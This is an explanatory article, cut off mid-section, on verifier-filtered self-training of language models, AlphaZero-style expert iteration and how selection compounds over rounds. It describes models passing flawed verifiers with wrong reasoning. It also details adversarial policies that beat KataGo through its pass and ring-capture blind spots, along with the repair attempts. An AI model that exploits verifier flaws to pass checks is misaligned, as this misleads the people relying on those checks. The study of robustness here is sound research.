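# Accumulated selection in self-training loops filtered by a verifier

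## What is a verifier-filtered self-training loop?

Verifier-filtered self-training is a way of improving an AI model, usually a language model, with its own output. The model produces many candidate answers, an automatic checker accepts some of them, and the developers train the model further on the accepted ones. The trained model then produces the next batch.

In an example with invented counts, a language model that is mediocre at arithmetic writes eight worked solutions to each of 1,000 sums, 8,000 in all. The developers discard every solution whose final number doesn't match the answer key, leaving 3,000. They fine-tune the model on those, adjusting its weights to make similar text more probable. The model then tries the same sums again. This time 4,500 solutions survive, including a few for sums on which all eight earlier attempts failed. The developers use these 4,500 for the next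 round of training. This procedure is used in practice, and it needs no human-written solutions, only the list of correct numbers.

Only the last line of a solution is checked against the answer key. A solution that drops a carry and then cancels the mistake with a second one will pass, and the model trains on both mistakes. A flawless solution that ends in "1,204" where the key has "1204" may fail. These loops are worth studying to learn whether such errors fade or accumulate as the cycle repeats, and how far many small filtering steps can move a model from where it began.

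### The loop and its vocabulary

Written as an algorithm, the loop looks like this:

1. Take the original model as the first generator.
2. Draw several candidate solutions to each problem from the generator.
3. Run the verifier on every candidate and discard the ones it rejects.
4. Thin out the rest if need be, for instance by removing duplicates or capping the number per problem.
5. Fine-tune on what remains, starting either from the current generator or from the original model.
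6. Make the result the new generator and go back to step 2, until accuracy on unseen problems stops rising or the budget runs out.

The *generator* is the model that writes the candidates and that the developers retrain. The *verifier* is whatever accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. It is an answer key for sums, a test suite for programs and a proof checker for formal mathematics. For tasks without such a check, such as essays or advice, developers use another model to judge the candidates. One pass through steps 2 to 6 is a *round*.

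The *acceptance rate* is the share of candidates that the verifier accepts, which is 37.5% in the first round of the example. It depends heavily on the generator. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project that trains models to work with weather data, reports 31.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 55.0% for one with 27 billion on the same kind of task. If the generator never produces a candidate that the verifier accepts, the loop has no data to train on.

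A *false accept* is a wrong or unwanted output that the verifier accepts, like the solution with two cancelling slips. A *false reject* is a good output that it rejects, like the one with the stray comma. False rejects mostly waste samples, although they can push the model towards whatever format the verifier reads correctly. False accepts are more serious because they become training data.

*Selection pressure* is the degree to which filtering shifts probability towards outputs that the verifier favours. A little notation makes it exact. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the generator gives solution y to problem x, and a(x) for its acceptance rate on that problem. With a verifier that only says yes or no, the accepted solutions follow a new distribution:

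q(y | x) = p(y | x) / a(x) if the verifier accepts y, and 0 if it does not.

Fine-tuning then moves the generator towards q. If the generator matched q exactly, every acceptable solution would become 1/a(x) times as probable as before. For a sum that the generator gets right one time in four, that is a factor of four. For a sum that it always gets right, filtering changes nothing. An incorrect solution that passes gains by the same factor as a correct solution to the same problem, because the formula depends on whether a solution passed, not on whether it is correct.

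*daVinci-Agency* (2026) directly tests how much the filter contributes beyond the extra training. It fine-tuned GLM-4.6, an open model, on 1,181 self-generated trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task over many steps. With filtered trajectories, the model's average score over a set of benchmarks was 0.421. With the same number of unfiltered trajectories, it was 0.205, and the model was worse than before any fine-tuning. The gap is large, but the test covers only one model and one kind of task.

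### Three procedures from 2022 and 2023

The general scheme predates language models that could reason in words. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the name *expert iteration* for a system that played the board game Hex. A slow tree search improved on the moves of a fast neural network, the network learned to imitate the search, and the improved network then guided a stronger search. The best-known related system is the game-playing program AlphaZero. The language-model versions mostly replaced the tree search with a cruder method, sampling outputs and keeping those that pass the verifier.

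In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to write out its reasoning before answering. They had plenty of questions with known answers but hardly any written reasoning to train on. Their Self-Taught Reasoner starts with about ten worked examples, which go into the prompt before each question. The model (GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters) writes one chain of reasoning and one answer per question, without random sampling. If the answer matches the key, the reasoning goes into the training set.

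If the model's answer does not match the correct one, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt and writes reasoning that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalisation. If the second attempt reaches the marked answer, its reasoning also joins the training set, with the hint deleted as though the model had worked unaided. They then fine-tune the original model on the combined set, have the fine-tuned model attempt the questions again, and repeat the process until accuracy levels off.

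A plain loop gets no training data from problems the generator never solves, so it stalls once it has collected solutions to the rest. Rationalisation addresses this weakness, but how much it helped varied between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, the final model had trained on reasoning generated without a hint for 78.2% of the questions and with a hint for a further 8.5%. It reached 72.5% accuracy, against 68.8% for a run without rationalisation. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, rationalisation added 0.5% of the questions and made little difference.

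Showing the model the answer also invites false accepts, since the model can then arrive at it by any route. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) dropped this step because, in preliminary experiments, it led to many more solutions with a correct answer and incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues reported the same problem when they drew more varied samples by raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, they got more lucky answers and worse models. Singh and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and did not report this problem. The difference may be due to the models used. Zelikman and colleagues' model, GPT-J, solved about 3% of GSM8K before training, and a generator that weak probably owes a larger share of its correct answers to luck.

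Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses no hints and, in its first form, runs only once. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem. The researchers removed solutions with a wrong answer or a miscalculated step, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, counting 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different. They combined these with the human solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set.

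LLaMA-7B, the smallest model, produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, of which only 5.25 were distinct, and its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions per problem, but only 2.78 were distinct, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't guarantee a good training set. Yuan and colleagues attributed the lack of variety to overfitting, with the larger model having learned its training problems too well to find other ways of solving them.

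Singh and colleagues made the process repeat again in a procedure they call ReST-EM. They used Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. Each round samples 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem, and keeps up to ten per problem that match the known answer or pass the tests. Fine-tuning uses only that round's accepted solutions and always starts from the pretrained model. ReST-EM modifies an earlier procedure, ReST, in which each round continues from the last model and also trains on human-written outputs.

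EM stands for expectation-maximisation, an older statistical method that alternates between two steps. Here, the first step estimates the distribution q defined above by sampling and filtering, and the second fits the model to it by fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues show that alternating these steps never lowers a bound on the probability that the verifier accepts an output. Their result assumes that both steps are exact, but finite sampling and training make them approximate. It also covers only acceptance by the verifier, and accepted outputs may be incorrect if the verifier is flawed.

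### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a standard way to train agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. For software repair, the verifier is a test suite, and developers discard any run whose patch fails it. Slinko and colleagues consider this wasteful because failed runs make up most of the data on hard tasks, and many steps in those runs are sound. They had a second model mark the faulty steps and trained on the rest. This raised the share of resolved tasks by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary filter.

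Large developers tend to use the loop as one stage of a longer pipeline. DeepSeek-AI described an influential version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It fine-tuned a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand conversational examples and then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and reward. It sampled from the resulting model, kept the outputs that passed a filter, and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base, followed by more reinforcement learning. The final model could therefore inherit what the first stage of reinforcement learning had taught only through the text of the accepted samples.

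*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes a very similar design. Its developers drew four candidates per query from a model that had just finished reinforcement learning, filtered them for correctness and other criteria, and kept about a million. They used these to train a new model from the clean pretraining checkpoint, then put it through a second stage of reinforcement learning. In both pipelines, filtered fine-tuning happens once, between stages that apply a different kind of selection, so counting only the filtering rounds would understate how much selection went into the finished model.

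Smaller projects also fine-tune on filtered runs before reinforcement learning. *T²PO* (2026) fine-tuned a base model for a single pass on its own high-scoring runs to stop it from producing malformed actions. Further passes kept lowering the training loss, but they weakened the model's reasoning and hampered the reinforcement learning that followed.

Unlike the filtered loop, policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the kind these pipelines use, also learns from rejected samples. DeepSeek's variant, GRPO, compares each candidate's reward with the average for its group, then makes the better candidates more probable and the worse ones less probable. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares the two methods on a synthetic counting task, using the same model, prompts and verifier. Accuracy was 77.8% with GRPO, 66.9% with one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 70.1% with three rounds.

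Distillation overlaps with self-training loops but is distinct from them. It trains a model to give directly what a more compute-intensive procedure, or a stronger model, would have given. *Marathoner* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-9B on 40,820 successful trajectories that passed a filter on task reward, but a separate model, Kimi K3, produced them all. The student never supplies the next batch, so there is no loop. In Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the student does generate the text, but specialised teacher models score each token and no verifier takes part. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final stage of this kind, added because successive stages of reinforcement learning had weakened skills learned earlier. Its teachers are checkpoints from the model's own earlier training. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026),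 the developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 also report distilling larger or specialised models into a student using the student's own output.

### Where the variants differ

The three older procedures share a skeleton and differ in details that affect what accumulates.

| | STaR | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Until accuracy levels off | One | A few |
| Training starts from | The original model | The pretrained model, as it was before fine-tuning on human solutions | The original model |
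| Older data | Dropped each round | Human-written solutions stay in | Dropped each round |
| Solutions drawn per problem | One, plus one with a hint after a failure | Up to 100 | 32 or 64 |
| Solutions kept per problem | At most one | One per distinct list of equations | At most ten |
| Problems | Fixed, except for longer sums added late in one experiment | Fixed | Fixed |

All three restart from an early model's weights, but past selection still affects the new model because its training data come from the latest generator, which earlier rounds have already shifted. Restarting seems to protect abilities the loop does not train. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the last round on one PaLM 2 model. Continuing did about as well on APPS, the training task, but substantially worse on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data.

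Some current projects restart from the pretrained checkpoint, while others continue from the previous round. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a preliminary model only to build data and trains the final one from the pretrained checkpoint, much as DeepSeek-AI did. Chaudhry continues from the previous round, as does *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that take in new information while they reason. Both train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise fixed model, and this may limit the damage that continuing can do.

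When few samples pass the verifier, keeping accepted samples from earlier rounds gives the next round more training data. In *Never Stop Thinking*, 221 of 1,320 episodes passed the first round's filter, and 291 of 2,640 passed in the pool for the second. If all of the first 221 stayed in the pool, the second round added only 70. But pooling also keeps any sample the verifier wrongly accepted in round one, however much the generator improves. When each round uses only fresh samples, an error stays in the training set only if the generator repeats it and the verifier misses it again.

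The number of solutions kept per problem determines which problems dominate the training set. Chaudhry drew 192 samples for each of 100 prompts, 34 of them hard, and kept every accepted solution except exact duplicates. The hard prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions kept, or about 7%. A cap reduces the imbalance. Under ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem, an easy problem with 32 accepted solutions outweighs a hard one with two by five to one instead of sixteen to one. Li, Tian and Wang (2026) train a theorem prover in *Compile to Compress* and balance the data by type, keeping roughly as many proofs found at the first attempt as proofs the model repaired after an error.

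Any rule for choosing among accepted solutions is a further filter. *Zephyrus-R1* keeps at most two per question and ranks them by fewest execution errors, then fewest turns, then shortest response, so the training set is selected for brevity as well as correctness.

The loop also makes less progress over time on a fixed set of problems. Acceptance rates climb, the factor 1/a(x) falls towards one on the problems the generator can solve, and the ones it never solves contribute nothing. A good spread of difficulty postpones this. In Zelikman and colleagues' addition experiments without rationalisation, the model did poorly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. In a run with rationalisation, they added longer sums shortly before the twentieth round. Accuracy on the original lengths appeared to improve quickly, and the model solved many sums of nine and ten digits,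 lengths it had never trained on, though training also became less stable. *Motif 3* describes deliberately generating difficult tasks around the decisions at which a preliminary model tended to fail. AlphaZero did not need such measures because it played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did.

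## How did AlphaZero train a network to reproduce its own search?

DeepMind's AlphaZero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, learned board games through a form of expert iteration, in which a neural network is trained on the results of its own searches. They are the best-measured case of a network learning to reproduce its own search, because their developers could rate the same network with and without search on a single scale.

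### The expert and the apprentice

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* describes the method for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect a pair of opposite edges. The *apprentice* is a fast neural network that evaluates a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. The *expert* is a slow tree search that plays out thousands of possible continuations before selecting a move, using the apprentice's probabilities to prioritize which moves to explore. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself, the expert searches from positions in those games, and the researchers train a new apprentice on the search results and use it to guide the next round's search.

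*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search finds strong moves from one position but learns nothing that carries over to another. The network generalizes across positions. The search's strength limits what a new network can gain from imitating it, so progress depends on how much stronger the search is than the current network and how closely the new network can imitate it.

Anthony and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a search that counts how often it tries each move. One learned to predict only the most-tried move, and the other learned to predict the whole distribution of counts. Both mispredicted the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the second was roughly 50 Elo points stronger. (On the Elo rating scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) When two moves are nearly as good as each other, the counts split between them, so training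 penalizes the second network only slightly for confusing them. AlphaGo Zero uses the same kind of training target as the second network.

Before starting the loop, they trained a network to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move with no network to guide it. After four batches of 100,000 positions, the network, playing without any search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so one pass through the network could replace 10,000 simulations on a small 9×9 board.

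Adding the network to the search then produced a player that beat the plain search in 97% of games, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. As training continued, later apprentices (the network without search) comfortably beat earlier experts (the network with search).

### One round of AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind developed the same idea independently for Go. Players place black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, capture groups that they surround completely, and win by controlling more of the board. DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero had learned the game from random play, without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its network, which takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v that estimates who will win.

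**Self-play.** The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself.

**Search at each move.** Before every move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation walks down the tree of possible continuations, taking at every position the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that the search has so far reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has neglected:

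U = c · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program runs the network on it once and averages the resulting v into the Q of every move along the path. The search therefore starts with moves to which the network gives high probability and shifts towards those with higher Q.

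After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, written π, which become the network's policy target. In an invented example, the network gave move A 10% and move B 40%, and the search then made 1,600 visits, 1,200 to A and 240 to B. The target for this position is 75% for A and 15% for B. The program also uses the counts to pick its move. For the first 30 moves it picks in proportion to them, to keep the games varied, and after that it takes the most-visited move.

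When the game ends, the program applies the scoring rules and labels every position with a value target z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

**Retraining.** The developers adjust the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c′‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the game's actual result. The second distils the search into the network by pulling the network's move probabilities towards the search's. The last term keeps the weights small. Training draws positions at random from the most recent 500,000 games, which make up 20 batches of self-play.

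Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

The longer of DeepMind's two runs lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extends the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero halves the search to 800 simulations per move and, because chess has draws, predicts the expected result rather than the chance of winning. It also drops the gate, so a single network updates continually and always plays against its own latest version. In training for chess, it played 44 million games in nine hours.

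### How strong is the network without search?

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in a tournament as a separate player that chose its most probable move without search. It scored 3,055 Elo, and the same network with search scored 5,185. AlphaGo Fan, the older program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, scored 3,144 using search on 176 graphics processors.

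A network that evaluates each position once thus came within 90 points of a program that had used a large search to beat a professional. The network started from random weights and was trained without human games. It learned only from visit counts and the results of games between players that used search, so its strength without search came from those earlier searches.

The gap of 2,130 points is just as real, but ratings that far apart don't reliably predict results. Taken literally, they would mean that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. The gap also exaggerates how far the network was behind the search it had learned from, because the tournament allowed five seconds per move, about twelve times as long as a search in training.

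A second measurement comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in much the same way. In an appendix to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate its strongest network at the time at 2,738 Elo without search, the level of a weak professional. Searching with eight simulations per move added about 325 points. With 512 simulations, it reached 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player. These ratings are rough because they rest on a chain of comparisons between programs, and they use a different scale from DeepMind's.

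The KataGo data also show that a network can fail to absorb everything search adds. Without search, that network won only 27 of 3,200 games against a much earlier KataGo network that ran 1,600 simulations per move. It had not overtaken the earlier network with search after at least 15,000 GPU-days of training, whereas in Hex the later apprentices had overtaken the earlier experts. The reason may be that full-size Go leaves far more for search to work out than Hex on 81 cells.

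KataGo would still play at a professional level if a user turned off its search. Limiting search during play removes the strength that search would add, but the network keeps what it learned from past searches during training.

### Where this differs from filtering

Unlike the filtered loop, AlphaGo Zero trains on positions from lost games as well as won ones. The value target is −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, and the policy target is the search's visit counts in both cases. Selection happens within each position, where the search shifts probability from some moves to others.

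When a verifier accepts a solution that contains a mistake, the mistake enters the training data too. In AlphaGo Zero, training makes a bad move more likely only if the search favored it, even if the move was played in a won game. The only filter in the usual sense is the gate, which accepts or rejects whole networks. It seems to be unnecessary, since AlphaZero worked without it and Anthony and colleagues found no need for one in Hex.

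The other difference is the verifier. The rules of Go always determine the winner correctly, though DeepMind's implementation gives up a little accuracy for speed. AlphaGo Zero resigns games that it rates as clearly lost, so the network's own estimate settles those results. To limit mistaken resignations, the developers had it play a tenth of its games to the end and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations lost a winnable game. AlphaZero scores very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

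A larger qualification is that the rules score only finished games. During a game, the search relies mostly on the network's value estimates, and these determine the visit counts that the network then learns from. The loop therefore contains a second, learned evaluator, which is corrected only by the results of actual games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that the network's errors tend to cancel out because the search averages over many positions. That should work for errors that vary from one position to the next, but it wouldn't help with an error that the network makes in every position of a certain kind.

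### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for errors of that sort by training an attacking program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They used a variant of AlphaZero's method with two changes. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it. To predict KataGo's replies, its search queried KataGo's network instead of its own. The attacker could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. The attacker started from random weights and faced steadily stronger versions of KataGo, first without search and later with increasing amounts of search.

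The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without removing them, and the attacker passed too. Under the scoring rules used, an area containing enemy stones did not count for KataGo.

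Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, then trained a second attacker. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo lost 97.3% of games to it with 4,096 simulations per move, well above what KataGo needs to beat any human. For most of a lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. Other people later beat several other strong Go programs the same way.

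Search was much more effective against the passing trick than against the ring attack. The passing trick worked in every test game against KataGo without search, but in only about 15% once KataGo ran eight simulations. A version of the attacker that used more compute, simulating KataGo's search as well as its network, still worked at eight simulations but succeeded in only 8% of games at sixteen. The ring attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. This is probably because a short search from a premature pass reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result, while the capture of a ring is many moves away, and to get there the search has to rely on the same network that misjudges rings.

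### The attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that ran just 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

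In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later networks and tried two others. By then, KataGo's developers had raised the share of prepared positions to a few tenths of a percent. New ring attacks still worked, and so did an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

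Tseng and colleagues' own first repair alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each version of KataGo won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. The final version still lost often to the ninth attacker, and also to a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions.

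| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, before any repair | Ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, prepared positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, prepared positions | Ring, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
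| December 2023, prepared positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023, prepared positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, prepared positions, some from the newer attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

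In most cases, the repairs lowered attackers' win rates for a comparable amount of search, and Wang and colleagues needed more computing power for each point of win rate than before. They think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing power. But the new attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the network it beat, so in these results attacking still took far less computing power than defending.

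The remaining repair changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might miss a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of professional strength using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too.

### Why self-play left these weaknesses

With the convolutional design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues tentatively suggest that self-play is the most likely cause. Both sides use the same network in self-play, so if it rates a ring-shaped group as safe, the side that owns the group doesn't defend it and the other side doesn't attack it. The group is therefore rarely captured, and few game results contradict the network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that any move may be tried, but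 attacking a ring takes a long run of moves that look bad until the last one, and noise is unlikely to produce the whole run.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and that self-play tends to find and remove easy exploits. KataGo's training did remove easy exploits, but it left the system far from unexploitable.

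This is an error of coverage because the training games contained too few positions of the relevant kind. An error of the judge would be a scoring program that credited KataGo with stones it had lost, for example. The passing trick can look like a judge error because human players would agree to remove the stray stones and would call the game a win for KataGo. Wang and colleagues reject some observers' suggestion that KataGo was just playing by human conventions. They had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and the scoring rules in their matches, which its network received as an input, were at least as common in its training as any other set.

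The prepared positions worked against the original attack, which supports the diagnosis of poor coverage. The developers added a few starting positions without changing the rules, and the network learned to handle them under the same judge. Later failures complicate the diagnosis. After nine rounds and a great many games against ring attacks, the network still lost to rings with a slightly different interior, though humans find all the variants about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learns about one variant doesn't carry over smoothly to the next. Coverage therefore depends partly on how well the network generalises, and the worse it generalises, the more variants the training games have to include.

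Errors of coverage and errors of the judge need different remedies. More play in the neglected positions corrects an error of coverage, provided someone finds those positions, because the judge gives the right verdict once the game reaches them. If the judge itself is wrong, more play in the affected positions produces more false accepts, and training on those teaches the generator the mistake. A loop with a fallible verifier can have both problems, and poor coverage may then hide the verifier's faults for a while, because a fault does no damage until the generator produces an output that triggers it.

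## How does selection add up over the rounds?

In the simplest case, selection doesn't add up, because all of it happens in the first round. This case has one problem, a verifier that always gives the same verdict on a given solution, and a generator that fits its training data perfectly. After round one, the generator produces only accepted solutions. The verifier therefore accepts every candidate in round two and in every later round, and training reproduces the same generator.

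*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) takes this distribution, the model's own correct solutions, as the ideal target for training on problems with checkable answers. It uses KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare other training sets with that target. KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over outputs drawn from the new distribution, measured in nats. In the simple case, every remaining output is 1/a(x) times as probable as it was, so the generator has moved −ln a(x) nats from the original model. This total depends only on the original acceptance rate, a(x), so it is fixed before the loop starts. It is 0.69 nats for a problem that the original model solves half the time, 1.39 for one it solves a quarter of the time and 4.61 for one it solves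 once in a hundred attempts.

Drawing more candidates doesn't raise this cap. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one worth 1 and the other 0. Best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, moves this model by 0.46 nats at n = 4 and by no more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The extra draws only make the good output more likely to appear.

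Second rounds usually help, partly because real generators don't fit their data perfectly. In the invented arithmetic example, the number of accepted solutions rose from 3,000 to 4,500 out of 8,000. A generator that had fitted the first 3,000 perfectly would have solved each of those sums at every attempt. Some of the improvement in later rounds therefore comes from fitting the solutions accepted in round one more closely, so a rising acceptance rate is weak evidence that selection is compounding. Selection can compound only if the verifier or the problems provide new alternatives for the filter to select from.

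### Ranking the candidates

Once every candidate passes, a yes-or-no check has nothing left to remove, but a ranking can still select among them, because one usually scores higher than the others.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained language models to produce in one draw what best-of-n would have picked from n. They point out that applying best-of-n to a model that already produces best-of-n outputs is the same as applying best-of-n² to the original model. M rounds of best-of-n therefore equal a single round of best-of-n^M. For example, if four candidates are each the best of a different group of four, the best of those four is the best of all sixteen. Training after each round means developers don't have to repeat the earlier selection, because the new model already produces the selected kind of output in one draw.

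Five rounds of best-of-4 thus select as strongly as one round of best-of-1,024, but they take only 20 draws per prompt, four in each round, instead of 1,024. A single draw from the finished model is then as good, by the verifier's scores, as the best of 1,024 draws from the original model.

The standard formula for how far best-of-n moves a model is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For the example, it gives these figures.

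| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Draws per prompt so far | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 8 | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 12 | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.55 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 20 | 0.64 | 5.93 |

Each round moves the generator 0.64 nats from its predecessor. After five rounds, the finished model is 5.93 nats from the original, which is more than the sum of the five steps, 3.18 nats.

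The KL divergences of the individual rounds don't add up to the divergence between the finished model and the original, because each one averages over a different set of outputs. The 0.64 nats for round one is an average over all the outputs selected in that round, many of them mediocre. The finished model's outputs come almost entirely from the top of the original model's range, and round one had already made those nearly four times as probable, which contributes almost ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Averaged over the finished model's outputs, the five rounds contribute 1.38, 1.37, 1.34, 1.20 and 0.64 nats, for a total of 5.93, and only the last round's contribution is as small as its own KL divergence.

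Smaller steps make the discrepancy larger. Ten rounds of best-of-2 also take 20 draws and equal best-of-1,024, but each round moves the generator only 0.19 nats from the previous one, and these steps sum to 1.93 nats. A developer who compared each new model only with its predecessor would see ten small changes and miss two thirds of the total.

Ranking also treats individual outputs differently from a yes-or-no filter, under which an accepted solution never loses probability. An output that scores better than 90% of what the original model produces becomes 2.9 times as probable as it originally was after one round of best-of-4, and 3.3 times as probable after two. Its score doesn't change, but by round three most of the outputs it is compared with score higher, so its probability falls to about 8% of the original value. After round four its probability is close to zero.

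Beirami and colleagues show that the formula behind these figures gives an upper bound, so the total is at most 5.93 nats. The bound's error is no more than 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. For n = 1,024, that probability must be well below one in two million to guarantee that the bound is close. A page of text usually meets this condition, but a one-word answer doesn't. If the best possible answer has a one-in-fifty chance under the original model, the total cannot exceed −ln(1/50), or 3.91 nats, however many rounds follow. At that limit, all candidates tie for the top score, as in the simple case.

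Best-of-n output scores higher than a single draw from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 80% after one round of best-of-4 and 99.9% after five. Most of the visible improvement therefore comes early, while the KL divergence keeps growing by almost 1.39 nats a round.

Sessa and colleagues tested the composition rule on article summaries, with a separate model scoring whether each summary followed from its article. They ran their method once with n set to 4, 8 and 16, and repeatedly with n set to 2 and 4. Scores in the single runs levelled off, sooner for smaller n, while scores in the repeated runs kept improving. At a given KL divergence from the original model, the two kinds of run scored about the same, so repetition improved scores by moving the model further from the original. In a version that repeats best-of-2 on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the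 KL divergence from the original grew linearly, as the rule predicts after the first few rounds. Google DeepMind used this version to fine-tune several of the Gemma models it released.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Faster WIND* that repeated ranking converges if the set of possible outputs is finite and the original model gives each of them nonzero probability. It converges to a model that no other model can beat more than half the time when the same scores decide the winner, which means that all its probability lies on the top-scoring outputs.

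### Graded acceptance

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a softer filter than always picking the best candidate. Its motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, whose users see four pictures and choose one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures end up in datasets on which later generators train. In the paper's model, a picture y competes against K − 1 others and wins with a probability proportional to e^{r(y)}, where the reward r(y) measures how much people like it.

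When the pool of candidates is very large, one round gives

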